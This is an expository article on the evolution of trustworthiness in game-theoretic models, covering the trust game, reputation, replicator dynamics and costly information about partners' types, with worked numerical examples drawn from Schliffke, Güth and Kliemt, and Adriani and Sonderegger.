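# Evolution of cooperation and trustworthiness among learning agents that can observe reputations

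## The trust problem and how populations of agents change

The study of how trustworthiness evolves combines game theory, economics and biology. Its central question is whether agents who honour others' trust can persist in a population where cheating brings a larger gain in any single dealing. The agents may be animals, people, firms or computer programs. Theorists model their dealings as simple mathematical games, which specify what each party can do and what each outcome is worth. They use equations to describe how the make-up of the population changes when some kinds of agent do better than others. Much of the work concerns reputation, meaning information about an agent's past conduct that others can see before they deal with it.

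### The trust game

Many exchanges need one party to go first. For example, a buyer may pay before the seller decides whether to send the parcel. The trust game models this in two moves. The first mover either trusts or declines. If she declines, the game ends and both players get s. If she trusts, the second mover either rewards her, which gives both of them r, or exploits her, which gives him 1 and her 0. The payoffs satisfy 1 > r > s > 0. *Personal Relationships and the Evolution of Trust* (Schliffke, 2009) analyses this game and illustrates it with s = 0.33 and r = 0.66.

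| What happens | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|
| She declines | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| She trusts, he rewards | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| She trusts, he exploits | 0 | 1 |

We can predict how selfish players will act by working backward from the last move. Once trusted, a selfish second mover exploits that trust because doing so gets him 1 instead of 0.66. The first mover can anticipate this, so she declines to trust him, which gets her 0.33 instead of 0. Both end up with 0.33, although both would have got 0.66 if she had trusted him and he had honored that trust.

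The second mover loses here too, and would bind himself in advance if he could. An unbacked promise does not help, because once the first mover has trusted him, he still chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0.66. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, describe two solutions. Institutions such as contract let a person change his own later payoffs before the other party moves. Or he may have internalised a norm, without strategically deciding to, so that he no longer wants to exploit. Evolutionary work on trust is mostly about how people could come to have internalised norms if they cost money.

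### The donation game

Work on reputation often uses something simpler. In the donation game one player may pay a cost c to give another a larger benefit b. Take b = 3 and c = 1. A selfish donor keeps the 1. When two players each get the chance to help the other, mutual help leaves both with 2 and mutual refusal leaves both with 0, while a lone helper ends at −1 and the player who took the help and gave nothing ends at 3. Noeske (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, writes the prisoner's dilemma in this form. (The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, and both would do better if both cooperated.)

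The donation game is attractive because it contains only one decision, to help or to refuse, and so only one kind of act to record. Records also serve a different purpose than in the trust game, where the first mover uses her partner's record to predict what he will do next. The recipient of a donation takes no action for the donor to predict, so a donor who helps only people with good records is rewarding past conduct or looking after his own record.

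### Letting preferences evolve

Economic models usually take preferences as given. Güth and Yaari (1992) instead proposed treating them as the outcome of an evolutionary process. The idea had several precursors, but Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, single out this paper as particularly influential on later formal models. As Noeske describes it, Güth and Yaari studied a bargaining game in which some people tend to reject unfair offers even though rejection costs them money. These people gained materially when others could see this tendency. Güth and Kliemt (1998) gave the method its name in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*.

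Agents choose rationally according to their own preferences, given what they know about their partner and the population. They do not consider evolutionary success. Their choices produce material payoffs, which are objective gains such as money or offspring. Types of agent that earn higher material payoffs become more common. The new mix of types changes what first movers can expect from a stranger, which changes their choices, and the cycle repeats.

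For the trust game, the method needs only one number beyond the payoffs. Let m be the subjective value that a second mover puts on acting well, so that exploitation feels to him like 1 − m instead of 1. He rewards trust when r exceeds 1 − m, that is, when m > 1 − r. With r = 0.66 the threshold is 0.34. A second mover with m = 0.5 values exploitation at 0.5 and reward at 0.66, and he rewards. Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, in *From Teleology to Evolution*, call m a conscience, and "behaviorally effective" once it passes the threshold. (In the paper with Peleg, m enters with the opposite sign, so the trustworthy type there has a sufficiently negative m. The logic is the same.)

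Every m above the threshold produces the same behaviour, as does every m below it, so the continuum of consciences reduces to two types: a trustworthy one that rewards trust and an exploitative one that does not. Berninghaus and colleagues include m when working out how people behave, but set it to zero when calculating their material payoffs. The second mover with m = 0.5 is content with 0.66, but he earns 0.34 less than an exploiter in the same position. His conscience can benefit him materially only by changing how other people treat him, which requires them to have some way of recognising it.

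An older argument about firms supports separating motive from success in this way. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, recall the economist Armen Alchian's 1950 point that competition removes unprofitable firms whatever their managers are trying to do. Engineers who run a company for the sake of quality may never think about maximising profit, but their company survives if quality is what makes money in the long run.

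The approach makes strong assumptions. Choices have to settle down much faster than preferences change, which Alger and Weibull report as the usual interpretation. Agents also have to play a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent would want to deviate alone, given its own preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* contains the objection that this restriction is artificial, and that dropping it can undermine the finding that concern for others evolves. In the trust game, the restriction rules out agents who have selfish preferences but reward trust anyway, by habit or by design. Such agents may not be rare. Models of direct evolution remove choice altogether and give each agent a fixed rule of behaviour. Berninghaus and colleagues find that the two kinds of model give qualitatively similar results for trust, but they insist that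 the explanations differ and that only evidence about how people come to act can settle which one is true.

### Type, act and reputation

A type is a lasting disposition, such as having m above the threshold. An act is what an agent does on one occasion, and a reputation is what others can see of its past acts. In a single trust game between strangers, an agent's act reveals its type, because only an agent with m > 1 − r has any reason to reward trust. But when future partners are watching, a selfish agent may also reward trust so that they will trust it later, and its record will look the same as that of an agent with a conscience.

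Güth and Kliemt discuss how a seller's record on the auction site eBay can mislead buyers. A seller can collect good marks on many small sales and then cheat on a large one. He can also buy a trading name with a good record, which accurately describes past sales that someone else made. An honest seller can get a bad mark when a deal fails by accident.

An agent who sincerely prefers to reward trust may still exploit it when the stakes rise. Suppose the payoffs grow tenfold, so that exploitation brings 10 and reward 6.6, while m stays at 0.5. The threshold for m is now 3.4, so an agent who rewarded trust in every small deal exploits it in the large one, even though his preference hasn't changed. In these models, "trustworthy" always means trustworthy at given stakes, and a record earned at low stakes is weaker evidence about behavior at high ones.

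### The replicator equation

To turn payoffs into population change, theorists need a rule. The commonest is replicator dynamics, under which a type's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. Write x for the share of trustworthy types, π(T) for their average material payoff and π(E) for that of exploitative types. The population average is xπ(T) + (1 − x)π(E). If the share x grows at a rate equal to π(T) minus that average, a line of algebra gives

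dx/dt = x(1 − x)[π(T) − π(E)].

The bracket sets the direction. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either type is rare and fastest at an even split.

To work through one step with Schliffke's payoffs, suppose that nobody can tell the types apart, 80 per cent of the population is trustworthy, and each agent plays each role half the time. A first mover who trusts expects 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.528, more than the 0.33 from not trusting, so everybody trusts. Both types earn 0.528 as first movers, but as second movers the trustworthy earn 0.66 and the exploitative earn 1. Averaged over the two roles, π(T) = 0.594 and π(E) = 0.764. The difference is −0.17, and x(1 − x) is 0.16, so dx/dt = −0.0272. If one unit of time is treated as a single step, the trustworthy share drops from 80 to about 77.3 per cent. It then drops to about 74.3 per cent in the next step, a slightly larger fall because the population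 is more mixed.

Cooperation does worse in the donation game. If some agents always help and others never do, and partners meet at random in a very large population, both groups receive the same help but only the helpers give up c. The bracket is therefore −c = −1 whatever the mix, and helping dies out unless every agent starts as a helper. Helpers do slightly worse still in Noeske's finite-population version, because a helper cannot receive his own help. With five helpers among ten agents, a helper earns (4/9) × 3 − 1 = 0.33 on average and a refuser earns (5/9) × 3 = 1.67. The population average is 1, and it falls towards 0 as refusers spread, because under replicator dynamics the type that earns more spreads even when this lowers the total.

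### Stable and neutrally stable mixes

A population mix is stable if it returns to itself after a small disturbance. In the donation game, a population of refusers is stable. If helpers make up 1 per cent of it, they earn about −0.97 while the refusers earn 0.03, so the helpers' share shrinks back towards zero. A population of only helpers also does not change while there are no refusers to multiply, but it is unstable because a single refuser is enough to start its decline.

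Biologists have a closely related test for a strategy that everyone in a population uses. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, states it as follows, with w(A, B) for the payoff of an agent who plays A against one who plays B. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every rival B and every sufficiently small share δ of agents who play B,

(1 − δ)w(A, A) + δw(A, B) > (1 − δ)w(B, A) + δw(B, B).

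The left side is the average payoff of the established strategy, and the right side is that of the newcomers. If A is refusal and B is helping, the left side is 3δ and the right side is 3δ − 1, so refusal meets the condition.

Sometimes the two types earn the same. This happens in the trust game with hidden types when only 20 per cent are trustworthy. Trusting a stranger then brings 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.132 on average, less than 0.33, so every first mover declines and everybody earns 0.33. The equation therefore gives zero change. If the trustworthy share rises by accident to 25 per cent, it stays there. Such a mix is neutrally stable, meaning that after a small change the population neither returns to its earlier mix nor moves further from it. But as Güth and Kliemt point out, a first mover who occasionally trusts by mistake gives the exploitative types a small advantage, and the trustworthy types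 then slowly disappear.

### Reproduction, imitation, learning and drift

The replicator equation does not specify how a type's share of the population grows. Agents that earn more may leave more offspring, who inherit their type, or other agents may copy them. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives the equation as the simplest description of both inheritance and social learning. Schliffke has something like imitation in mind when he suggests that people who keep seeing others make more money may eventually switch to the behaviour that earns it. Imitation can be much faster than reproduction. Noeske treats the tendency to reciprocate as a cultural norm that changes through imitation and education, while altruism and spite, which he takes to change more rarely through genes, stay fixed. Unlike inheritance, imitation also leaves open what exactly passes from one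 agent to the next, since a trader can copy a successful rival's honest practices without acquiring the conscience behind them.

An agent can also learn on its own, without offspring or another agent to copy, by trying things and doing more of what worked. Güth and colleagues remark that a variable standing for a population share can, in a related setting, stand for the probability with which one learner picks an option, so similar mathematics may describe a population or a single learner. The match is loose, because a type with share zero stays at zero in the replicator equation, whereas a learner who experiments can discover behaviour that nobody around him practises. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey the replicator equation alongside other rules, including best-response dynamics, in which agents switch to whatever does best against the current mix of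 strategies.

In their simplest form, all these rules assume a population so large that random effects average out. In a population of 100 they do not, and the result is neutral drift, which is random change in the shares of types that have the same payoff. If 20 of 100 agents are trustworthy and nobody trusts, the number of trustworthy agents may drift to 17 or 26, depending on who happens to leave offspring or attract imitators. If it drifts above 50, trusting a stranger starts to give a better payoff than not trusting, the types no longer have equal payoffs, and selection replaces chance as the main cause of change.

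Unlike drift in a population's mix of types, behavioural drift is a change in one agent's conduct over time, through further training, updates or accumulated memory. It can happen even when selection is not changing how common any type is. A software agent may complete a thousand honest trades, receive an update, and then treat its next partner differently, with the thousand trades still on its record.

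## Known partners and strangers

A conscience benefits its holder only when others can recognise it, so how well trustworthy agents do depends on what first movers know about their partners. Güth and Kliemt (1994), in *Competition or Co-operation*, worked out the two extreme cases, in which first movers either always or never know their partner's type.

### The two extremes

Suppose first that types are visible. A first mover trusts a trustworthy partner, because r is more than s, and turns down an exploitative one, because s is more than 0. Both types choose this way when they move first, so they earn the same in that role. As second movers the trustworthy earn r and the exploiters earn s. Write D for the trustworthy type's advantage, summed over the two roles. Here D = r − s. Each agent spends half its time in each role, so the replicator equation becomes

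dx/dt = ½x(1 − x)D.

D is positive for every population mix, so the trustworthy share rises to one from any starting value above zero. With s = 0.33 and r = 0.66, the share rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in about 56 units of time. Exploiters never collect their payoff of 1, because nobody who can see that they are exploiters will trust them.

When types are hidden, a first mover knows only the trustworthy share x, and she trusts a stranger if the average return, xr, exceeds s. The threshold is therefore x = s/r, which is 0.5 with these payoffs. When x is above the threshold, D = −(1 − r) = −0.34, and the trustworthy share falls to the threshold. When x is below it, nobody trusts, so D = 0 and the share stays where it is.

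Mistakes slowly wear down these neutrally stable mixes. If first movers do the opposite of what they intend with probability ε, then below s/r, D = −ε(1 − r), which is −0.017 when ε = 0.05. The fall from 80 to 50 per cent takes about 9 units of time, and the fall from 50 to 1 per cent takes about 540. Someone who watched such a population for a while at 49 per cent could easily think it was stable.

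The result holds even if first movers are not rational. *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices* (2025) applies the replicator equation to both the habit of trusting and the habit of honouring trust. As long as some agents trust, trustworthiness falls towards zero, and trust then dies out.

### When some partners are known

Most people deal both with partners they know, such as relatives, colleagues and regular customers, and with strangers. Schliffke combines the two cases by letting the first mover know her partner's type in a share λ of encounters. He calls these encounters personal relationships, though they need not be private. The first mover only needs enough reliable information to tell the two types apart.

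The two kinds of encounter feed into one population, so their effects add up. Below s/r strangers are never trusted, and only the known encounters separate the types:

D = λ(r − s).

Above s/r the trustworthy still gain r − s among known partners, but they lose 1 − r among strangers:

D = λ(r − s) − (1 − λ)(1 − r) = λ(1 − s) − (1 − r).

The first expression is positive for any λ above zero. The second is positive only when λ exceeds

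λ* = (1 − r)/(1 − s).

The denominator, 1 − s, is the sum of the trustworthy agents' gain from recognition, r − s, and the exploiters' gain from anonymity, 1 − r. So λ* is the exploiters' gain as a fraction of this sum. If λ is above λ*, the trustworthy agents take over whatever their initial share. If λ is below λ*, their share rises or falls to s/r and stays there.

With s = 0.33 and r = 0.66, λ* is 0.34/0.67, or about 0.51, and the resting share is 0.5. At λ = 0.3, the trustworthy have an advantage of 0.099 below the resting share and a disadvantage of 0.139 above it. At λ = 0.6, they have an advantage both below it (0.198) and above it (0.062).

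Somewhat surprisingly, the resting share does not depend on λ. The population moves toward 50 per cent whether 1 or 50 in every 100 encounters are with known partners, though the pull from below is far weaker at 1 in 100. The threshold s/r comes from what first movers require before they trust a stranger, and that requirement is the same however rarely they meet one.

At exactly s/r, a first mover is indifferent about trusting a stranger. Schliffke leaves the first mover's choice at that point undefined and argues that the mix of types is stable because selection pushes it back from either side. For λ = 0.3, the two types earn the same if first movers trust about 42 per cent of strangers. The average payoff is then about 0.45, compared with 0.66 if everybody were trustworthy and 0.33 if nobody trusted, so the mixed population gets a little over a third of the possible gain from trust.

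The payoffs matter as much as λ does:

| s | r | λ needed for a takeover (λ*) | Resting share below it (s/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

A higher r leaves less to gain from exploitation, so a small circle of known partners is enough. A higher s makes declining more attractive, which raises λ*. It also raises the resting share, because first movers with a good alternative trust strangers only if more of the population is trustworthy. In the last row, 91 per cent of agents are trustworthy at rest even though rewarded trust is barely better than no trust, so a high share of trustworthy agents doesn't prove that anyone benefits much from honesty.

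Güth and colleagues derive the same fraction, (1 − r)/(1 − s), from a different model. In theirs, some first movers can always recognise types and the others never can, and the fraction applies to the share who can. The fraction is the same because it makes no difference to the second mover why a first mover knows his type.

### Mistakes about known partners

People also misjudge those they think they know. Schliffke adds an error probability ε to both kinds of encounter. A first mover now turns down a known trustworthy partner with probability ε, and with the same probability she trusts a known exploiter. Among known partners the trustworthy earn (1 − ε)r + εs as second movers and the exploiters earn (1 − ε)s + ε. The difference is (1 − ε)(r − s) − ε(1 − s). Among strangers the trustworthy lose ε(1 − r) below s/r and (1 − ε)(1 − r) above it. Weighting the two by λ and 1 − λ and collecting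 terms gives

D = λ(1 − 2ε)(r − s) − ε(1 − r) when x is below s/r,

D = λ(1 − 2ε)(1 − s) − (1 − ε)(1 − r) when x is above s/r.

(Schliffke's paper prints these two lines under each other's conditions, but the thresholds he draws from them are right.) Each line yields a critical λ. Under the lower one, ε(1 − r)/[(1 − 2ε)(r − s)], trustworthiness dies out. Over the upper one, (1 − ε)(1 − r)/[(1 − 2ε)(1 − s)], it takes over. In between the population rests at s/r as before. For s = 0.33 and r = 0.66:

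| Error rate ε | Trustworthiness dies out if λ is below | It takes over if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

A 5 per cent error rate, which destroys trustworthiness among pure strangers, does little harm once 6 per cent of encounters are with known partners. Schliffke concludes that the mixed world withstands errors well, and the table supports this for error rates up to about 10 per cent. The lower threshold rises steeply after that. Both thresholds reach 1 at ε = 0.33, and beyond it exploiters win even if every partner is known, because a mistake in an exploiter's favour is worth 1 − s = 0.67 to him, while a correct judgement is worth only r − s = 0.33 to a trustworthy agent. One mistake therefore cancels two correct judgements.

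He makes an exception for cases where r is close to s. With s = 0.6 and r = 0.66, a 5 per cent error rate already puts the lower threshold at 0.31.

Schliffke says that misjudging a partner is formally the same as choosing the wrong move by accident, but that is true only if the first mover does not know that she misjudges people. In Güth and colleagues' model, she does know. If she reads her partner correctly 95 per cent of the time and only 3 per cent of the population is trustworthy, a partner who looks trustworthy is so with probability 0.0285/(0.0285 + 0.0485), or 0.37. Trusting him brings her 0.37 × 0.66 = 0.24 on average, less than the 0.33 she gets by declining, so she declines despite the good sign. With these payoffs, she ignores good signs whenever fewer than 5 per cent of agents are trustworthy, and she ignores bad signs and trusts everybody when more than 95 per cent are.

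Both of Schliffke's end points shift as a result. Trustworthy agents gain nothing from looking trustworthy while they make up less than 5 per cent of the population, so they cannot grow from a tiny share, and occasional slips eliminate them. At the other end, exploiters do well once they are rare enough for first movers to overlook the signs, and a population with many known partners settles at 95 per cent trustworthy instead of 100. This agrees with Güth and Kliemt's essay on online trade, which says that under imperfect detection the trustworthy need sufficient numbers at the start and some exploiters always find a niche. Schliffke's finding that trustworthy agents take over completely from any starting share holds for slips of the hand, or for people who overrate their own judgement.

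### Trusting strangers too readily

So far, the two types behave alike as first movers. Schliffke also considers trustworthy agents who trust every stranger, however few honest people there are. They might assume that others see the game as they do, or simply want it to be cooperative. They still turn down partners they know to be exploitative, and exploiters calculate as before.

Nothing changes above s/r, where everybody trusts strangers anyway. Below it, a trustworthy first mover who meets a stranger earns xr on average. As a second mover the trustworthy agent earns r from the share x of first movers who trust him and s from the rest. The exploiter takes a safe s as first mover, and as second mover he earns 1 from the share x and s from the rest. The difference among strangers is x(2r − 1) − s. Adding the known encounters gives

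D = x(1 − λ)(2r − 1) + λr − s.

If r is above one half, D now rises with x, which it did not before. Over-trusting agents benefit one another by trading where cautious agents would not, and this happens more often when there are more of them. When they are rare, their trust mostly benefits exploiters.

When s = 0.5, r = 0.75 and λ = 0.55, λ exceeds λ*, which is 0.5, so trustworthy agents who calculate properly would take over from any starting share. For the over-trusting agents, D = 0.225x − 0.0875, which is zero at x = 0.39. If they start at a share of 0.3, they earn 0.225 as first movers and 0.575 as second movers among strangers, a total of 0.8, while exploiters earn 0.5 and 0.65, a total of 1.15. Encounters with strangers are 45 per cent of the total, so the loss of 0.35 has a weighted value of 0.158. The weighted gain among known partners is 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.138. The over-trusting agents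 are therefore 0.02 behind, and they fall further behind as their share shrinks, until none are left. If they start at 0.6, the weighted loss among strangers is only 0.09, which is less than the same gain of 0.138, so they take over the whole population.

Their readiness to trust thus makes their success depend on starting numbers, when it would otherwise be certain. With the other payoffs, s = 0.33 and r = 0.66, the over-trusting die out from any start if λ is below about 0.34, whereas cautious trustworthy agents would have held half the population at the same λ. Schliffke suggests, but does not model, a possible cycle between more and less trust. Repeated exploitation might teach the over-trusting caution, after which their share would recover and they might grow careless again.

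### Free recognition and equal stakes

Schliffke intends λ to cover family ties, repeated business, and strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which a player repeats the partner's last move. In each case, the first mover learns her partner's type without effort or expense. That is plausible in a village. Güth and Ockenfels observe that where no authority enforces promises, cooperation based on trust usually requires small groups in which people know who is trustworthy or can at least make a fair guess. In a larger society, somebody has to ask around, check references or pay for a rating service. λ is then no longer a fixed number, because it depends on how much effort or money first movers decide to spend on recognizing their partners' types.

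Known partners in the model are also random draws from the population. A first mover who recognises an exploiter can decline and take s, but she cannot look for a better partner. The model therefore probably overstates how well exploiters do, since most people who know a cheat stop dealing with him.

A more serious problem, which Schliffke raises himself, is that every encounter in the model has the same stakes. A real company may sign many small agreements with a familiar partner on little more than trust, but insist on a detailed written contract when the sums are large rather than rely on the relationship. Schliffke concludes that counting familiar partners would overstate the effective λ, and that the mixed population may be the more realistic outcome.

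His equations let us quantify this. Suppose 60 per cent of encounters are with known partners, well above λ* = 0.51, but each encounter with a stranger carries three times the stakes. Above s/r, the trustworthy gain 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.198 among known partners and lose 0.4 × 3 × 0.34 = 0.408 among strangers, so they fall back to one half. The known partners' share of the total stakes, rather than their share of encounters, has to exceed λ*, and here it is 0.6/1.8, or one third.

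The calculation assumes that agents' consciences are strong enough to make them honour trust at triple stakes, which requires m above 1.02. If the population instead consisted of exploiters and agents with m = 0.5, who honour trust only in small deals, no first mover would trust a stranger with a large deal, so the weaker conscience would not lower an agent's payoff there. It would spread through the small deals. In that case, the trustworthiness that survives most easily is the kind that fails when the stakes are high, and the written contracts of Schliffke's company seem a sensible response.

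### Judging strangers by oneself

Every agent in these models knows exactly how many agents are trustworthy. As Berninghaus and colleagues point out, in a very large population an agent's own type gives it no information about a stranger. In a small population, trustworthy agents are slightly less likely than exploiters to meet a trustworthy stranger. If five agents out of ten are trustworthy, each of them has four trustworthy partners among the other nine, while an exploiter has five. If s/r is 0.5, exploiters will therefore trust strangers, but trustworthy agents will not.

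Psychologists have found that people expect others to resemble them. Adriani and Sonderegger (2013), in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Consensus Effect*, show that this can be rational when people do not know the composition of the population. Each person has at least one observation of the population, herself, so if she is honest, that is some evidence that honesty is common.

In the simplest version, each person starts out treating every value of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She knows her own type and sees the type of one randomly drawn person other than her future partner. An honest person who sees another honest person puts the chance that a stranger is honest at 3/4. An exploiter who sees another exploiter puts it at 1/4, and anyone who sees the type opposite to her own puts it at 1/2. Partners' types stay hidden throughout, so λ is zero, the case in which trustworthiness did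 worst.

Their worked example gives the first mover 22 if she declines, 80 if she trusts an honest partner and 0 if she trusts a cheat. Cheating brings the second mover 10 more than honesty would. It is worth trusting a stranger if he is honest with probability above 22/80 = 0.275. So all the honest trust, and so do exploiters who happen to have seen an honest person. Exploiters who have seen another exploiter stay out, and they make up a share 1 − x of their type. The honest type's advantage is

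D = (1 − x)(80x − 22) − 10[x + x(1 − x)].

The first part is what cautious exploiters lose by not trading, and the second is what exploiters gain by cheating those who trust them. At x = 0.6, four in ten exploiters stay out and each misses an expected 48 − 22 = 26, which lowers the average exploiter's payoff by 10.4. Cheating brings in 10 on the 84 per cent of occasions when the partner trusts, an average of 8.4, so honest agents are ahead by 2. At x = 0.9 they are behind by 4.9, because hardly any exploiters are still cautious. At x = 0.3 they are behind by 3.7, because so many agents cheat that trusting strangers brings little gain. The advantage is zero at about 0.42 and 0.755. A population that starts above 0.42 moves to 0.755 and stays there, with about three honest agents to every exploiter. A population that starts below 0.42 ends with only exploiters, which is also a stable outcome.

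So hidden types can coexist, and the mix is properly stable, whereas Güth and Kliemt's hidden-type mixes survive only until somebody makes a mistake. But the temptation in the example is mild. Divided by 90, the payoffs correspond to a trust game with r of about 0.89 and s of about 0.24. (The second mover's payoff when nobody trusts him is different, but it cancels when the types are compared.) At those values Schliffke's λ* would be only about 0.15. With s = 0.33 and r = 0.66 the mechanism fails completely, because the honest type's gain from extra trusting, less what its own members lose to cheats' extra earnings, depends on 0.32x − 0.33, which is negative for every x. In general, the mechanism requires that an honest partner be worth more than twice as much to the first mover as cheating is to the second, and that the payoff from declining not be too high.

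Trusting strangers more readily ruins honest agents in Schliffke's model but saves them in the other model because different agents make the mistake. In Schliffke's model, over-trusting agents trust when doing so loses money, while exploiters rightly withhold trust. In the other model at x = 0.755, trusting makes money, but exploiters wrongly withhold trust because they assume others are like themselves.

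More information about the population therefore hurts the honest, because it removes the one advantage they have among strangers. If each person in the worked example sees two others instead of one, fewer exploiters stay out by mistake, and D becomes negative at every x, so the stable mix disappears. Adriani and Sonderegger prove that some payoffs still support a stable mix for any finite number of observations, but the range of suitable payoffs shrinks. In their plots for 4, 8 and 12 observations, the gain from cheating is only 0.06, compared with 4.8 for the value of an honest partner, and the honest share still falls as the number of observations rises. Raising λ has the opposite effect, because knowing more about the particular partner favours the trustworthy.

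Law enforcement can have the same effect. If an institution prevents cheating in a fifth of all dealings, trusting becomes safe enough that even the most pessimistic exploiter trades. The average payoff over the two roles at first rises from about 98 to about 106, while the honest share is still 0.755. But because nobody stays out any more and exploiters still gain from cheating in the other four fifths of dealings, honest agents die out and the average falls to 64. At other payoffs, better enforcement raises the honest share, so this example shows that enforcement can backfire but isn't an argument against courts.

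Adriani and Sonderegger cite a finding by Butler and colleagues that fits the model closely: trustworthy people trust more, get cheated more often, and make fuller use of profitable trades. They also cite experiments by Engelmann and Strobel, in which participants stopped judging others by themselves once they were told how the people in their group had behaved. This supports the view that judging others by oneself is a reasonable use of scarce information. It also means that the mechanism would stop working if such information were published.

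The hardest case for the model is an exploiter who trusts strangers regardless of what he sees. At x = 0.755, he would earn as much as honest agents when moving first and about 9.4 more when moving second, so he would spread. Adriani and Sonderegger exclude him by assuming that evolution shapes what people want from an exchange, but neither gives them accurate beliefs about the population at birth nor makes them trust automatically. They argue that trial and error is too crude to supply such beliefs, and that a fixed urge to trust would stop people from using what they know about acquaintances. The second argument seems weaker, since a person could trust all strangers by habit and still look carefully at people he knows, as Schliffke's over-trusting agents do.

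## What it costs to find out whom to trust

If first movers have to pay to learn a partner's type, the knowledge is worth paying for only while both honest partners and cheats are common. If nearly everyone is honest, a first mover can trust everybody and rarely regret it, and if nearly everyone cheats, she can turn everybody away and rarely miss a good deal. Trustworthiness therefore has difficulty taking over completely, because it spreads only while people check, and they have less reason to check as it spreads.

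### Paying to see a partner's type

Güth and colleagues study this tension by letting two traits evolve together: a conscience, which makes a second mover honour trust, and the ability to recognise a conscience in others. Informed agents have this ability and see every partner's type, but C is deducted from their payoff in every encounter, whichever role they play. Uninformed agents avoid the deduction and know only x, the trustworthy share of the population. Agents don't choose whether to have the ability, which spreads when those who have it earn more.

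The ability helps only first movers. Agents move first half the time, so each turn as first mover has to earn back 2C. If x is below s/r, uninformed agents decline every deal and get s, while an informed agent gets r whenever her partner is trustworthy. Her advantage is x(r − s) − 2C. If x is above s/r, uninformed agents trust everybody, and an informed agent gets s instead of 0 whenever her partner is an exploiter. Her advantage is then (1 − x)s − 2C. Being informed therefore pays only when

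2C/(r − s) < x < (s − 2C)/s.

With s = 0.33, r = 0.66 and C = 0.03, information is worth its cost only when x is between about 0.18 and 0.82. Its advantage peaks at 0.165 per turn when x = s/r, where an uninformed first mover is least sure whether to trust. If C is above about 0.08, information costs too much at every value of x. Informed agents then die out, and the population behaves as it does when types are hidden. A firm that keeps records on everybody may still lower the cost, and Güth and Kliemt see this as a role for online rating services.

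For the second mover, the informed share of the population, p, has the same effect as λ has when recognition is free, so the threshold λ* applies to p. Above s/r, the trustworthy gain only if p exceeds 0.51, while below s/r any p above zero is enough. Unlike λ, p changes as the population evolves.

The share of trustworthy agents, x, and the share of informed agents, p, both stay constant at only one point with x above s/r. At that point, x = (s − 2C)/s = 0.82 and p = (1 − r)/(1 − s) = 0.51. Cheaper information doesn't lead to more informed agents in the end, because p depends on the second mover's payoffs and not on the price of information, C. If C falls from 0.03 to 0.01, x rises to 0.94 and p stays at 0.51. At C = 0.03, the average payoff is 0.60, a little less than agents would get if everybody could safely trust without checking.

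### Why the population circles

A population that starts away from the rest point never reaches it. Güth and colleagues assume that each share changes in proportion to the advantage of the type it counts. Above s/r this gives

dp/dt = k[(s − 2C) − sx],

dx/dt = h[(1 − s)p − (1 − r)],

where k and h are positive constants that set the speed of each process.

Suppose k = h = 1, 90 per cent of the population is trustworthy (x = 0.90), and 51 per cent is informed (p = 0.51). Exploiters are so rare that being informed costs more than it saves, so p starts to fall. Once p is below 0.51, exploiters meet enough uninformed partners to do better than trustworthy agents, and x falls too. When x drops below 0.82, being informed is worthwhile again, and p starts to rise from 0.45. Exploiters keep spreading until p is back at 0.51, by which time x has fallen to 0.74. The informed share then rises further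 to about 0.56, the trustworthy share recovers to 90 per cent, and the cycle repeats.

The swings don't die away because the change in x depends only on p and the change in p depends only on x, so neither share tends to correct itself. The population follows an ellipse around the rest point, and the size of the ellipse depends on where the population starts. The rest point is therefore neutrally stable. One circuit takes 2π/√(khs(1 − s)) units of time, regardless of r and C.

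These linear equations are a simplification, and a large enough ellipse would carry x above 1. The paper's appendix prevents this by slowing change to a halt near the edges, and the population still moves around closed loops. The replicator equation also gives closed loops as long as x stays above s/r. Under that equation, with the payoffs from the running example, a small loop takes about 140 units of time, more than twice as long as the trustworthy take to rise from 1 to 99 per cent when types are visible.

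The circling disappears if first movers can choose whether to check, as in an earlier model that *Trust in the Shadow of the Courts* (Brennan, Güth and Kliemt, 1997) summarises. If a check costs 0.06, all first movers buy one when the trustworthy share, x, is between 0.18 and 0.82, and none do otherwise. Within that range, x rises to 0.82. If it goes any higher, all first movers stop checking at once, exploiters gain, and x falls back, so 0.82 is a stable mix. When the ability to detect cheats is inherited, the population circles because that ability goes on declining for a while after cheats have begun to spread. Looking up a seller's record is closer to the model with choice, whereas a general habit of suspicion, which people gain and lose slowly, is closer to the model with inheritance.

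Letting first movers choose whether to buy information has a drawback when honest people are rare. Below x = 0.18 no rational first mover buys it, nobody trusts, and occasional mistakes then eliminate the trustworthy. If the ability to get information is inherited instead, some informed agents may remain even though they lose money by it, and they pick out the few honest partners. Güth and colleagues remark that nosiness "may not be such a bad thing altogether" and compare these agents to zealots who hate being exploited so much that they investigate everybody at any cost.

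If both shares adjust at the same speed, the equations imply that zealots can make trustworthiness take off when the trustworthy and informed shares add up to more than 18 per cent. With 10 per cent trustworthy and 5 per cent informed, the informed agents disappear before the trustworthy share reaches 18 per cent, the level at which being informed becomes worthwhile. With 10 per cent of each, the trustworthy share passes that level in time, and both shares grow. Mistakes make this harder. If uninformed agents trust by accident 5 per cent of the time, the trustworthy share does not grow until about 5 per cent of the population is informed.

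### Signals that are sometimes wrong

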